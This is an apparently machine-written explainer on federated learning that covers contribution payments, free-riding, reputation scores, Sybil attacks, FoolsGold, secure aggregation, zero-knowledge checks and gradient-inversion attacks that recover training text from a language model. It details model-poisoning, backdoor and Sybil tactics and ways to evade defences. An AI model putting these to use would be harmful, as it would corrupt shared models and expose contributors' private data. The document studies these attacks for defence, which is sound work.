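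The exact calculation needs a score for every possible group. With 20 hospitals that is 1,048,576 groups, and each may need its own training run. Organisers can approximate these values by sampling random orders in which the hospitals join. For 20 hospitals, 200 orders require about 4,000 models. If no single arrival can add more than 80 points, the typical error in a hospital's value is under 3 points. The server can also avoid retraining by averaging the updates it already has from each group and testing the result. That test still needs trusted data, so the small curator also decides how much each hospital is paid.

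A contributor can raise its total Shapley value by copying its data, even when every calculation is exact. If company A registers a second account with the same data, there are three identical contributors. Each comes first in a third of the orders and gets 26.7 points, so A now collects 53.3 and company B's share falls from 40 to 26.7, although the model is no better than before.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) showed, by training real models, that a party can raise its Shapley value by copying itself. One party held images of the digits 0 and 8, the other held 2 and 8, and the second party added up to four copies of itself. The combined Shapley value of the second party and its copies rose with each copy, while the honest party's fell. When the researchers replaced model accuracy with a measure of value that copies cannot raise, the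 two parties' payments stayed equal.

The alternative is to keep the measure of value and change the averaging. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible group of other contributors the same weight, does not reward copying when duplicates add nothing and data have diminishing returns. Here is how the two rules divide the 80 points:

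| Accounts held by A | Shapley: A | Shapley: B | Banzhaf: A | Banzhaf: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 20 | 5 |

Under the Banzhaf value A never gains by copying, but B still loses. A competitor could open a second account to halve B's income without losing any itself. The Banzhaf payments also no longer add up to 80. If the organiser scaled them up to pay out the full amount, copying would become profitable again, because A's two accounts would get two thirds of the money. Limiting the number of accounts per contributor would help more than a cleverer formula, if the organiser could enforce the limit.

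### Why contribute at all?

All of these payments assume that people already have data and are willing to use them. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, asked how much data companies would collect in the first place. A company's benefit in their model is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of its own data. Accuracy with $m$ examples is roughly

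$$a(m)=a_{\text{opt}}-2\sqrt{k/m},$$

where $a_{\text{opt}}$ is the best achievable accuracy and $k$ measures how hard the task is. If each example costs $c$, a company on its own does best with $k^{1/3}c^{-2/3}$ examples.

Suppose the best possible accuracy is 95%, $k$ is 125, and collecting 10,000 examples costs as much as one point of accuracy is worth. A company working alone collects 50,000 examples and gets 85%. If ten such companies each contributed 50,000 examples to a shared model, each would get about 91.8%. But a company that stopped contributing would still get 91.7% and would save costs worth 5 points of accuracy. Every company has this incentive, so they cut back until the ten together contribute only 50,000 examples and accuracy is 85% again. If one company can collect data slightly more cheaply than the others, it ends up contributing everything. Karimireddy and colleagues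 call this catastrophic free-riding.

Their remedy is for the server to give each company a model whose accuracy depends on what that company contributed, with no money involved. The server can deliberately worsen a model by adding noise or leaving out data. A company that contributes 50,000 examples gets a model with the 85% accuracy it could have reached alone. Each further example adds slightly more accuracy than is needed to justify the cost of collecting it, up to the accuracy the pooled data allows. In this scenario, each company would contribute about 130,000 examples and get a model with 93% accuracy.

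This greatly improves accuracy but barely increases the companies' overall benefit, because the extra data each one contributes costs it about as much as the 8-point gain is worth. The rule is designed to maximise the data contributed, and it leaves members roughly as well off as they would be alone. It also assumes that the organiser knows everyone's costs; otherwise, it has to leave members some of the benefit. The rule further assumes that the organiser can count real examples, whereas a federated server usually accepts the reported count without checking it. A project that publishes its finished model can't use the rule at all.

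### When the contributors are competitors

Unlike a free rider, a competitor may want the other contributors' models to be bad. In *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023) studied firms that benefit both from a good model of their own and from their rivals' errors. Such a firm can mislead its rivals and still correct for its own lie. Suppose three firms want to know an average, and their honest figures are 9, 10 and 11. If the first sends 39 instead of 9, the server returns 20. The first firm knows that the 30 it added raised the average by 10, so it recovers the true answer of 10, while the other two are left with 20. Every firm can do this, and Dorner and colleagues found that rational firms often distort their reports so heavily that working together becomes useless.

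Dorner and colleagues proposed penalties based on peer prediction, which judges each report against the others when nobody can check the truth. In the example, the false 39 is 28.5 away from the average of the other two reports, while the honest 9 would have been 1.5 away, so a charge that rises with the distance makes the lie expensive. If everyone is honest, the expected payments cancel out, and firms still prefer joining to learning alone. For simple averages, the server can send noisier answers to firms it suspects instead of charging them. The researchers proved that these rules restore near-full cooperation, and their experiments on handwritten characters and tweets gave similar results.

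This approach needs no trusted data because it compares each contribution with the others, but it again puts honest contributors with unusual data at a disadvantage. The payments cancel in expectation only if a firm doesn't know beforehand that its data differ from everyone else's. A hospital that knows it treats rare conditions would expect to pay a penalty every time it told the truth. The penalties also don't stop a saboteur who is willing to pay them.

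## Can trust be earned over time, and what stops a cheater from starting again under a new name?

Krum, the median and FLTrust aggregate each round's updates without using any record of contributors' past behavior. A server that keeps such a record can give more influence to contributors who have behaved well. The record, summarized as a number, is called a reputation. Reputation works fairly well against a cheater who keeps one name, but it does little against someone who can open accounts freely. Every known way of making new accounts harder to open also keeps out some honest people.

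### How a reputation is computed

Each round, some check gives every update a score $s_t$, for example 1 if the update improved the model and 0 if it did not. The server blends the score into a running average:

$$R_t = \beta R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,s_t .$$

A $\beta$ close to 1 gives old behaviour more influence. The server can use $R$ to weight each contributor's update when it averages them, or it can admit only contributors whose $R$ is above some threshold. Lakas and Ferrag use a threshold. Their score adds a participation bonus to the average of recent improvements, and the server still picks some little-known devices in case they turn out to be useful. They assume that everyone is honest, so their scheme finds helpful contributors but does not defend against hostile ones.

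Defensive schemes often use a smaller $\beta$ when the score falls, so that trust falls faster than it builds. Suppose a contributor starts with a score of 0.5, behaves well for twenty rounds, then attacks in every round and is caught each time. The table compares $\beta=0.9$ throughout with a rule that uses 0.9 for gains and 0.5 for losses.

| After round | Update | Same speed both ways | Faster loss |
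|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | good | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 20 | good | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 21 | bad | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| 22 | bad | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 25 | bad | 0.55 | 0.03 |

With an admission threshold of 0.5, the attacker gets six bad updates into the model under the slow rule and one under the fast rule. If the score instead sets each update's weight, the attacks add up to about 9.4 rounds at full weight under the slow rule and 1.9 under the fast rule.

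Neither rule stops the first attack, because the attacker's reputation is at its highest when the server applies the update and falls only afterward. One update was enough for the model-replacement backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, so a server with a reputation system still needs to limit the size of updates.

Losing trust quickly also hurts honest contributors when the check wrongly fails them. One wrong failure cuts a contributor's trust score from 0.94 to 0.47, and the contributor needs 16 good rounds to get back above 0.9. If the check fails honest updates 24% of the time, an honest contributor's long-run average score is 0.76 under the slow rule and 0.39 under the fast one.

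*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that attackers can behave well to gain trust before attacking, or collude to give one another high grades where contributors grade their peers. *FLARE* (2025) tests a variant of the first attack, in which the attacker sends honest updates 70% of the time and harmful ones 30%. Even with a perfect check, such an attacker would average 0.70 under the slow rule above. The fast rule would lower that to 0.32, not much below the unlucky honest contributor's 0.39.

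### EigenTrust

Reputation for anonymous strangers is older than federated learning. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tackled fake files on file-sharing networks. Users rated the people they had downloaded from, and a rating counted for more if it came from someone with a high reputation. If $c_{ij}$ is the share of user $i$'s trust that goes to user $j$, then $j$'s overall trust is

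$$t_j = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j .$$

Here $p_j$ is positive only for a few users whom everyone trusts from the start, such as the designers of the network, and $a$ sets how much trust they receive regardless of how others rate them. Cheaters who vouch only for one another, and whom nobody outside their group trusts, end up with no trust. In simulations with 40% malicious users, the share of downloads that were fake fell from about 87% to about 10%, and half of the remaining fakes came from honest users' mistakes.

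The attackers did better when some accounts shared only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to accounts that shared only fakes. They then needed about 400 genuine uploads for every 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each account mixed good and bad files. A federated system in which contributors grade each other has the same weakness, since an account that trains honestly can pass its trust to one that doesn't.

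### Two kinds of evidence

A contributor's reputation is only as reliable as the check used to build it. Of two designs from 2026, one tests updates on public data and the other checks whether they agree with the rest of the group.

Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, describe a network without a central server. After each round, at least three other participants test whether a contributor's update makes the model more accurate, each on a different part of a public benchmark, and the majority decides. The outcome $o$ is 1 or 0. The system keeps a count of good outcomes $g$ and bad outcomes $b$, both starting at 1, and ages them every round:

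$$g \leftarrow 0.95\,g + o,\qquad b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + (1-o),\qquad r=\frac{g}{g+b}.$$

The contributor in the trace above would reach 0.97 after twenty good rounds, and would then need ten attacks to fall below 0.5, or twenty-one without ageing. A newcomer and a veteran with mixed results may both score 0.5, but they can be told apart because the veteran's counts are larger.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 1,000 machines in nine cloud regions, with 200 available for training and 100 picked per round. They trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and added noise for privacy. When 20% of the contributors reversed their updates, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.3% without an attack and 73.1% for FLTrust, which uses a central server. Under Baruch and colleagues' attack, which uses small, plausible false updates, the method reached 67.3% and Krum reached 58.4%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge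 that these are single runs, so a half-point difference is not meaningful, but a nine-point difference probably is.

In the long run, a contributor's score $r$ settles at the rate at which its updates pass the test. Jia and colleagues report that after about 50 rounds, honest machines scored above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. But they describe the unreliable machines as failing 40% of the time, which by their formula should give a score near 0.6. Either the machines failed more often than that or the evaluators were harsher than the researchers assumed in their theory.

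The method and its evaluation have other gaps. The network weights each update by reputation times the number of training examples, so a contributor with a reputation of 0.1 can regain its influence by claiming ten times as much data, unless someone checks the claim. For backdoors, the paper reports accuracy on clean images but not how often the backdoor worked. Contributors can also train on the public benchmark. The analysis covers only attackers whose behavior never changes, so it doesn't apply to the patient attacker in the trace.

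*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) describes a way to score contributors without test data. The server mixes each update with its nearest neighbours and runs MultiKrum on the results. After a warm-up period, the neighbours' reputations also influence the mixing. A contributor earns trust when MultiKrum accepts its update, with an adjustment for how far the update lies from the others. At the end of a task, these trust scores feed into a lasting reputation that falls faster than it rises.

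Tests of a filter based on MultiKrum used 20 contributors, 6 of them malicious, on pictures of clothes and traffic signs and on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Against an attack on overall accuracy, the filter caught at least 99% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected less than 1% of honest ones. Against two backdoor attacks, it caught 96% to 99% of malicious updates but rejected 22% to 26% of honest ones. Some of those wrongful rejections were unrelated to the attacks, since MultiKrum always excludes some updates. The filter rejected about 19% of updates even when no contributors were malicious.

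A scheme in the same comparison that judged updates by their accuracy on test data did far worse on one of the backdoors, catching only 18% of the malicious updates on traffic signs, where the backdoor worked almost every time. This is a reason to doubt that the OpenCLAW-Nexus check would catch a backdoor.

Bouchiha and Blanc also tested attackers who behaved honestly for the first 0, 30 or 60 rounds. The filter caught 98% to 99% of them in every case, and the backdoor worked about 10% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing among ten classes. But wrongful rejections of honest contributors rose from 0% to 13% as the delay grew. In a larger group of 100 contributors, the filter caught only 86% of malicious updates.

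The reputation scores look excellent, at about 0.8 for honest contributors and below 0.1 for malicious ones, but they come from a simulation that accepts or rejects contributions at random, using the measured error rates. Every honest contributor therefore has the same chance of being wrongly rejected, whereas in practice the filter would tend to reject the same people each time. A hospital with rare patients would fail round after round, and its reputation would fall towards the attackers'. An accuracy test could prevent this if the benchmark included patients like the hospital's.

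### Starting again under a new name

In the trace with faster loss, the attacker's score is 0.47 after one attack. A new account starts at 0.5, so the attacker does better by switching to a new name. Building trust first doesn't help either, since twenty honest rounds gave the attacker 1.9 rounds of influence at full weight, while two new accounts that attack immediately get 1.0 each.

The obvious remedy for cheaters who return under new names is to start every newcomer with no reputation, but this hurts honest newcomers. EigenTrust started newcomers this way, and sent 10% of downloads to users with no reputation to give them a chance to earn one. Kamvar and colleagues recognized that an attacker with thousands of new accounts would fill that 10% with fake files and crowd out honest newcomers. They suggested making each new user pass a test that computers of the time could not, such as reading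 distorted text from an image.

Jia and colleagues make newcomers wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the averaging or take part in the most important votes. They added 300 fake accounts to a network of 1,000 honest machines that votes on whether to accept each new model. The network made the right decision 84.2% of the time when votes were weighted by reputation, 62.8% when each account had to solve a computational puzzle to join, and 47.6% when votes were weighted by a fixed deposit.

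The puzzle took five seconds, so the attacker could have obtained all 300 accounts with 25 minutes of computing. The comparison therefore shows mainly that a puzzle this quick to solve is a weak barrier. A starting score of 0.5 is also a weak barrier. If proven machines score 0.85, then 300 newcomers have as much voting weight as 176 proven machines, and 850 newcomers would hold a third of the total.

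### Douceur's argument

John Douceur of Microsoft Research gave the Sybil attack its name in 2002. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considers a computer that knows others only through the messages they send. Without a trusted authority, it can establish that two accounts belong to different parties only by setting them a task that one party could not do alone. He shows how this fails:

- Someone with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. Making the task harder doesn't help, since it would exclude the weakest honest ones.
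- Unless the system tests everyone at the same moment, even one slow machine can collect any number of identities, because it finishes one test and then takes the next under another name.
- If existing members vouch for new ones, a group of cheaters large enough to meet the required number of vouchers can admit as many false members as it likes.
- Even honest vouchers must test at the same moment as each other. If 1,000 honest members test separately and 50 vouchers are enough, one weak machine can show a different name to each group of 50 and end up with 20 identities.

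Douceur concludes that a large open system can't reliably stop one participant from posing as many, because that would require participants to have nearly equal resources, all identities to be tested at the same time, and fewer cheaters than the number of vouchers each new identity needs. He also points out that many systems that seem to have no authority implicitly depend on one. If accounts correspond to internet addresses, the system relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and a change in how they are assigned can break its security.

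Someone with 100 graphics cards who joins a shared training run under 100 accounts, and does real training on all of them, has contributed the work of 100 machines. The extra accounts are still a problem if the system gives each account equal weight, as the median and most voting schemes do.

### Spotting accounts that act alike

A server that can't prevent fake accounts might still recognise them. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) first shows how few fake accounts an attacker needs. Ten honest contributors each held the images of a different handwritten digit. One attacker with 1s labelled as 7s made the model read 36% of 1s as 7s. Two such accounts raised this to 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest contributor who had any 1s.

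Their defence, FoolsGold, assumes that accounts with a common goal send more similar updates than honest contributors with different data do. In each round the server does the following:

1. It adds up all the updates each contributor has sent so far, because single updates are noisy.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals and records each contributor's highest value.
3. It lowers the similarity for a contributor who resembles a suspicious account but is less suspicious itself, which protects honest contributors who happen to look like a Sybil.
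4. It subtracts each contributor's highest remaining similarity from 1, and rescales so that the most distinctive contributor gets 1.
5. It pushes the results towards 0 or 1. With the standard setting, and at least one contributor who resembles nobody, a similarity above about 0.62 means no weight and one below about 0.38 means full weight.

FoolsGold does nearly the opposite of Krum, which trusts updates that lie near each other. It also needs no honest majority. Fung and colleagues set 990 fake accounts against 10 honest contributors, and FoolsGold stopped the attack. More accounts make the similarity easier to see. Without the last step, the 990 accounts' tiny weights added up to a successful attack.

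Fung and colleagues acknowledge that FoolsGold gives a single attacker full weight, because its updates resemble nobody else's, and they recommend combining it with MultiKrum. Two accounts can also add opposite random noise to their updates, which makes the updates look different while the noise cancels in the sum. Comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions defeated this version of the attack. A more careful attacker can compute how similar its own accounts are and send poisoned updates only when the similarity is low enough. In one setting this took at least ten fake accounts for each honest contributor who held the targeted class, which is a barrier only if accounts are hard to create.

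FoolsGold also requires the server to see every individual update, so it doesn't work with secure aggregation. Like Krum, it compares every pair of contributors, which makes it slow in large groups. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that storing every contributor's history takes a lot of memory.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested FoolsGold on a model that predicts patient deaths. The study divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals that trained a shared model, and added fake hospitals from round 10 on. The table shows the results when the fake hospitals trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row shows a system that admits only licensed hospitals.

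| Defence | 5 fake hospitals | 10 fake hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Size limit | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Licensed hospitals only | 0.87 | 0.87 |

FoolsGold, which gives less weight to contributors whose updates resemble each other, can fail when the attacker adds noise. When five fake hospitals each added a large amount of independent noise to a shared random update, their updates resembled each other less than the real hospitals' did, because real hospitals learn similar things about who is likely to die. FoolsGold gradually cut off the real hospitals. By round 26 the fake ones had all the weight, and the score had fallen to 0.46. Tertulino and colleagues left out the comparison of important parameters that Fung and colleagues had used against noise. It might have helped, but the noise here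 affected every parameter.

Ten fake hospitals that each added the same large amount of noise to their updates couldn't get past Krum, because the updates were too far apart. Ten that sent identical updates got past Krum but not FoolsGold. An attacker who knows which defence is in use can choose the amount of noise to suit it.

### What an identity can cost

If the organiser cannot reliably recognise fake accounts from their contributions, it has to make them hard to create. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that only a central authority had solved the problem. The alternatives make cheating harder but don't rule it out.

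| Price of an identity | Whom it shuts out | Whom it favours | Whom the others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract or licence | Anonymous volunteers and unrecognised institutions | Established institutions | Whoever issues the licence |
| A key built into a processor | Owners of machines without one | People who can buy many machines | The manufacturer |
| Computation | Owners of phones and small computers | Owners of large machines | Whoever sets the tests and their timing |
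| Money at stake | People with nothing to spare | The rich, including rich saboteurs | Whoever rules that someone cheated |
| Proof of being one person | People who can't or won't take part in the check | People who can pay others to enrol for them | Whoever runs the check |

Hardware attestation, in which a processor proves which code it runs, can also be used to count machines, because each processor has its own key. Someone who wants more accounts then has to buy more processors or hack more phones, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put the cost of hacking at $25 per phone.

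A computational puzzle that contributors solve only once, on joining, does little to stop an attacker. Douceur showed that an attacker can solve such puzzles one after another and collect many identities. Contributors therefore have to keep solving puzzles, which takes computing power away from training unless the training itself is the puzzle.

A deposit can buy either entry for an account or influence in proportion to its size. If each account needs a $100 deposit, an attacker would have to tie up $33,100 to open 331 accounts, enough to outnumber the 330 outside machines in the *Agora* run. The attacker gets that money back unless someone catches the cheating, so the deposit deters cheating only as well as the checks detect it. If influence is instead proportional to the stake, as with the validators of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for machine-learning work, spreading $10,000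 over a hundred accounts gives no more influence than putting it in one, but anyone rich enough can buy control openly.

*Fortytwo* (2025), a proposal for strangers' machines to answer questions jointly, argues that requiring computation or stake favours people with capital. It also discusses proof of personhood, through in-person meetings or biometric scans, but notes problems with privacy and convenience. It instead has participants show that their machines can do the work well. This is fairer to someone with one good machine, but unless everyone takes the test at the same time, the same machine can pass it again under another name.

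Hospitals can meet the strictest entry requirement because public authorities already license them. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, a licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's documents and signs a digital credential for it. A program on a shared ledger then accepts updates only from accounts with a valid credential. During training, it rejected all 15,785 attempts by fake hospitals, and with 15 fake hospitals and ten real ones, the model did as well as it did without an attack. These results follow directly from the assumption that the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe. An attacker would have to deceive or bribe the issuer instead. The extra checks added about 1% to training time on a local machine. Fees were about $28 a round on the main Ethereum network, or 14 cents on a cheaper network built on top of it.

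A licence doesn't guarantee that a hospital will be honest. With plain averaging, the average score fell to 0.75 when the largest licensed hospital reversed its own outcomes, and to 0.41 when the two largest did. Using the median instead brought the score back to 0.89 in both cases. This worked because licensing ensured that two cheats among ten hospitals remained a minority.

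## How can an update be checked if nobody may see it?

The median, Krum, FLTrust and FoolsGold all require the server to see each contributor's update. But an update can reveal the private data behind it, so many federated systems hide updates from the server, which then can't tell honest updates from sabotaged ones. Researchers have found several ways to check updates while keeping the data private. Contributors can prove that a hidden update obeys a simple rule, or several servers can compare encrypted updates. Contributors can also add noise that protects their data but leaves the updates visible, or protected hardware can handle the data out of anyone's sight. All of these methods still require trust in a server, a group of servers or a chip manufacturer, and none shows that the data were true.

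### What an update gives away

Suppose a hospital trains on a single patient, aged 70, with three earlier admissions. The model predicts the length of stay by multiplying each of these two numbers by a weight and adding the results to a constant. It predicts 4 days and the patient stays 6, so the error is −2. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the input, which gives −140 for age and −6 for admissions. The gradient for the constant is the error, −2. Anyone who sees these three gradients can divide the first two by the third to get the patient's age, 70, and number of earlier admissions, 3.

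With more patients, the gradients add up, and the division gives a blend of all the records. This used to protect the records fairly well, but a neural network contains many units that each blend them differently, and attackers have become good at using those units to separate the records. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attacker who only watches normal training, in which contributors send one gradient per round. The attacker recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 photographs.

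### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates but hides the individual ones. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a version for phones, which also works for the three hospitals estimating the average stay. The hospitals' weighted updates were +0.02, +0.12 and −0.06, or 2, 12 and −6 in hundredths. Arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, and results above 500 stand for negative numbers, so 994 means −6.

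Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose A and B agree on 371, A and C on 582, and B and C on 713.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 371 + 582 | 955 |
| B | 12 | − 371 + 713 | 354 |
| C | −6 | − 582 − 713 | 699 |

The numbers sent add up to 2,008, which wraps around to 8, so the server learns that the total is +0.08. It learns nothing from A's 955 alone, because with random masks every update is equally likely to produce that number.

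Phones often drop out halfway, and then the masks don't cancel. If C never sends its number, the server has 955 + 354, which wraps around to 309, while the true sum for A and B is 14. To allow for this, every contributor splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the others. Any large enough group of them can rebuild a secret, and a smaller group learns nothing. The others can help the server rebuild C's masks, which come to 295 after wrapping, and the server subtracts them to get 309 − 295 = 14.

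But if C was only slow and its 699 arrives afterwards, the server can remove C's masks and read its update. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had each contributor add a second mask of its own. If a contributor drops out, the server may ask the others for shares of that contributor's pairwise masks. Otherwise it may ask for shares of the second mask, and honest contributors never reveal both for the same contributor.

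Each pair of contributors only needs to agree on a short random seed, which both expand into a mask for every parameter. This limits the extra data they send. With about a thousand phones and a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masks, and the protocol still works if up to a third of the phones drop out. The server does more of the work, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) points out that rebuilding the masks of dropped contributors takes most of the running time and that this work grows with the square of the group's size.

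The privacy guarantee depends on how the server behaves. If the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, more than half of the contributors must take part in rebuilding a secret. If it may lie about who dropped out, the threshold rises to two thirds. Phones have no independent way to recognise one another and get each other's keys through the server, so a malicious server could impersonate other phones at that stage. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because the code for that stage is small enough for outsiders to audit.

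### The masks also hide sabotage

All of these guarantees assume that contributors are honest. In the attack that lowers the estimated stay from 4 days to 3, someone at hospital A uses an update of −10.6. Weighting makes it −1.06, or −106 in hundredths, and masking turns that into 847, which A sends to the server. The three masked numbers now add up to 1,900, which wraps around to 900, or −1.00, and the estimate falls to 3. The total may look suspicious, but 847 looks just as random as 955 did, so the server can't tell which hospital is responsible.

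Masked numbers are easy to add up because the masks cancel in a sum, but they don't cancel in a median or in the distances that Krum needs. General methods can compute any function on hidden inputs, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) consider them too demanding for robust aggregation in a network of phones with one server (*RoFL*).

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Each contributor could use one to show that its update obeys a size limit, which is the simplest defence against a contributor who sends a huge update. Lycklama and colleagues combine such proofs with secure aggregation as follows:

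1. For each number $w$ in its update, the contributor publishes the pair $(g^{w}h^{r},\, g^{r})$. Here $r$ is its mask, and $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a group in which nobody knows how to recover a large random exponent. The pair is a commitment, which hides $w$ but prevents the contributor from changing it later.
2. The contributor adds a zero-knowledge proof that every $w$ lies in the allowed range. To limit the length of the whole update, it also proves that the sum of the squares is small enough.
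3. The server multiplies all the contributors' commitments. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the first parts give $g^{\sum w}h^{\sum r}$.
4. The server learns the total mask $\sum r$ through secure aggregation, removes it, and finds $\sum w$ by searching. The search is feasible because the sum is a small number.

The second part of the pair, $g^r$, lets the server check that the masks add up to the total. Without this check, a contributor could ruin the sum by using the wrong mask.

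A contributor has to prove both that the sum of squares is small and that each number is small. With only the first proof, if arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, a contributor could send 100 and pass the check, because its square, 10,000, wraps around to 0.

These proofs take a lot of computing. For an update with 8,192 parameters, a contributor needed 5.5 seconds to prove that every parameter was within the limit, and the server needed 0.57 seconds to check the proof. At that rate, proving one update to a model with 10 million parameters would take almost two hours. Lycklama and colleagues save time by having the server check only a random sample of parameters, chosen after the contributor has committed to all of them. If 1% of the parameters break the limit and the server checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the violations is about one in 23,000. But a contributor who exceeds the limit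 in only one parameter would probably go undetected, and sampling doesn't work for a limit on the update's overall length.

Other systems have reduced the computation these checks need. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 80 seconds of computing per contributor for updates with 250,000 numbers. *EIFFeL* (2021) can enforce any rule about an update and leaves out updates that fail. With 100 contributors, 10% of them poisoning the model, it took 2.4 seconds per round to train a digit classifier as accurate as one trained without an attack.

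*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) uses several servers to make proving that an input is valid about a hundred times faster than with conventional zero-knowledge proofs. Each contributor splits its number into random pieces and sends one to each server. For example, 12 could become 480 and 532, which add up to 1,012, or 12 if sums wrap around at 1,000. Each server adds up the pieces it has received, and the servers then combine their totals. Inputs stay private as long as one server is honest, but a malicious server can let an invalid input through, as Su, Bangalore and colleagues point out in *SCIF*.

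A proof that an update is within a size limit also does not show whether the update is useful. Lycklama and colleagues tested size limits against an attacker who controlled one of the 40 contributors in every round. A limit stopped the attacker from making the model label green cars as birds, because the honest contributors had enough pictures of cars to correct it. The limit did much less against attacks on rare inputs, such as planes in the colours of one airline. The researchers argue that this is hard to avoid because a good model has to learn from rare examples, and a rule strict enough to block the attacker would also block that learning.

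### Comparing encrypted updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In principle a server could run Krum or FLTrust this way, but sorting and comparing encrypted numbers is very slow. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that work by decrypting just enough to make the comparisons.

Their system has two or more servers, which must all cooperate to decrypt anything. The servers jointly create a random multiplier $r$ that none of them knows and multiply every contributor's encrypted update by it. To run Krum, they compute the squared distances between the encrypted updates and decrypt only the results. The updates of hospitals A, B and C were 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, so the squared distances are 0.04 between A and B, 0.09 between A and C, and 0.25 between B and C. If $r$ is 7, each squared distance is multiplied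 by 49, and the servers see 1.96, 4.41 and 12.25. The order is the same, which is all Krum needs, but it also shows the servers which hospitals' updates are most alike.

A contributor who works with one of the servers could compare its own update with the masked version and calculate $r$. Kasyap and colleagues respond by adding a random amount to each masked value, too small to change the order of the values.

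Their system also allows checks on the servers. Contributors publish a commitment to every parameter, and each server publishes evidence that its results match those commitments. The other server checks this evidence and refuses to help with decryption if anything is wrong. Kasyap and colleagues write that contributors can verify the result too, but in the protocol they describe, the other server does the checking, so the guarantee depends on at least one server being honest.

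The commitments seem to be a weak point. Each one is $g^{u}$, where $u$ is a parameter of the update and $g$ is public. If parameters are rounded to, say, 32 bits, anyone can find $u$ by trying values until one matches, which is how the server in Lycklama and colleagues' system finds the sum. Their system protects individual updates from this search with a random term $h^r$, which is missing here. Adding such a term would require changing the checks to account for it.

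Simple rules run quickly. With 200 contributors, 500,000 parameters and a cap on each parameter, each server took 3.5 seconds, compared with 31 seconds for ELSA, another two-server system, and 458 seconds for Prio. More elaborate rules require more communication. With 200 contributors and only 100,000 parameters, FLTrust needed about 0.5 GB, the trimmed mean 5.9 GB and Krum 26 GB. In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was about 90% without an attack, whether or not the updates were encrypted, and fell only slightly when 40% of contributors were malicious.

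### The sum leaks too

Even when individual updates are hidden, a contributor can sometimes recover others' training data, because every contributor sees the model before and after each round. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) shows how. The attacker computes the average gradient from the change in the model and subtracts its own part, which leaves the average of everyone else's. It then guesses sentences that could have produced this average and tests each guess by computing its gradient. When a sentence fits, the attacker subtracts that gradient as well, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find.

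In one test on a small language model, four other contributors trained on 128 sentences from film reviews. The attacker recovered 51 of the sentences word for word in one pass and 100 (78%) after eight, and none of its answers was wrong. In a smaller test with 32 short passages from emails, it recovered all of them. Secure aggregation wouldn't have helped, because the attacker used only the sum of the updates.

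The attack gets weaker as more text goes into each round. With 512 short sentences it recovered about 40% of the text, and with enough text it recovered almost nothing. A group of hospitals therefore has more reason to worry than a network that combines thousands of phones in each round. The attack works fully on only one family of language models. Limiting the size of the gradient did not weaken it, but adding random noise reduced recovery to zero at every noise level tested.

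### Noise and the people who exploit it

Differential privacy turns this kind of noise into a guarantee. A training method $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and a tiny $\delta$, including someone's data can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy and more noise.

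The amount of noise depends on who adds it. If contributors trust the server, the server can add noise once, to the sum. If they don't, each must add enough noise to protect its own update, which is called local differential privacy. With 100 contributors adding noise independently, the sum has ten times as much noise as if the server had added it.

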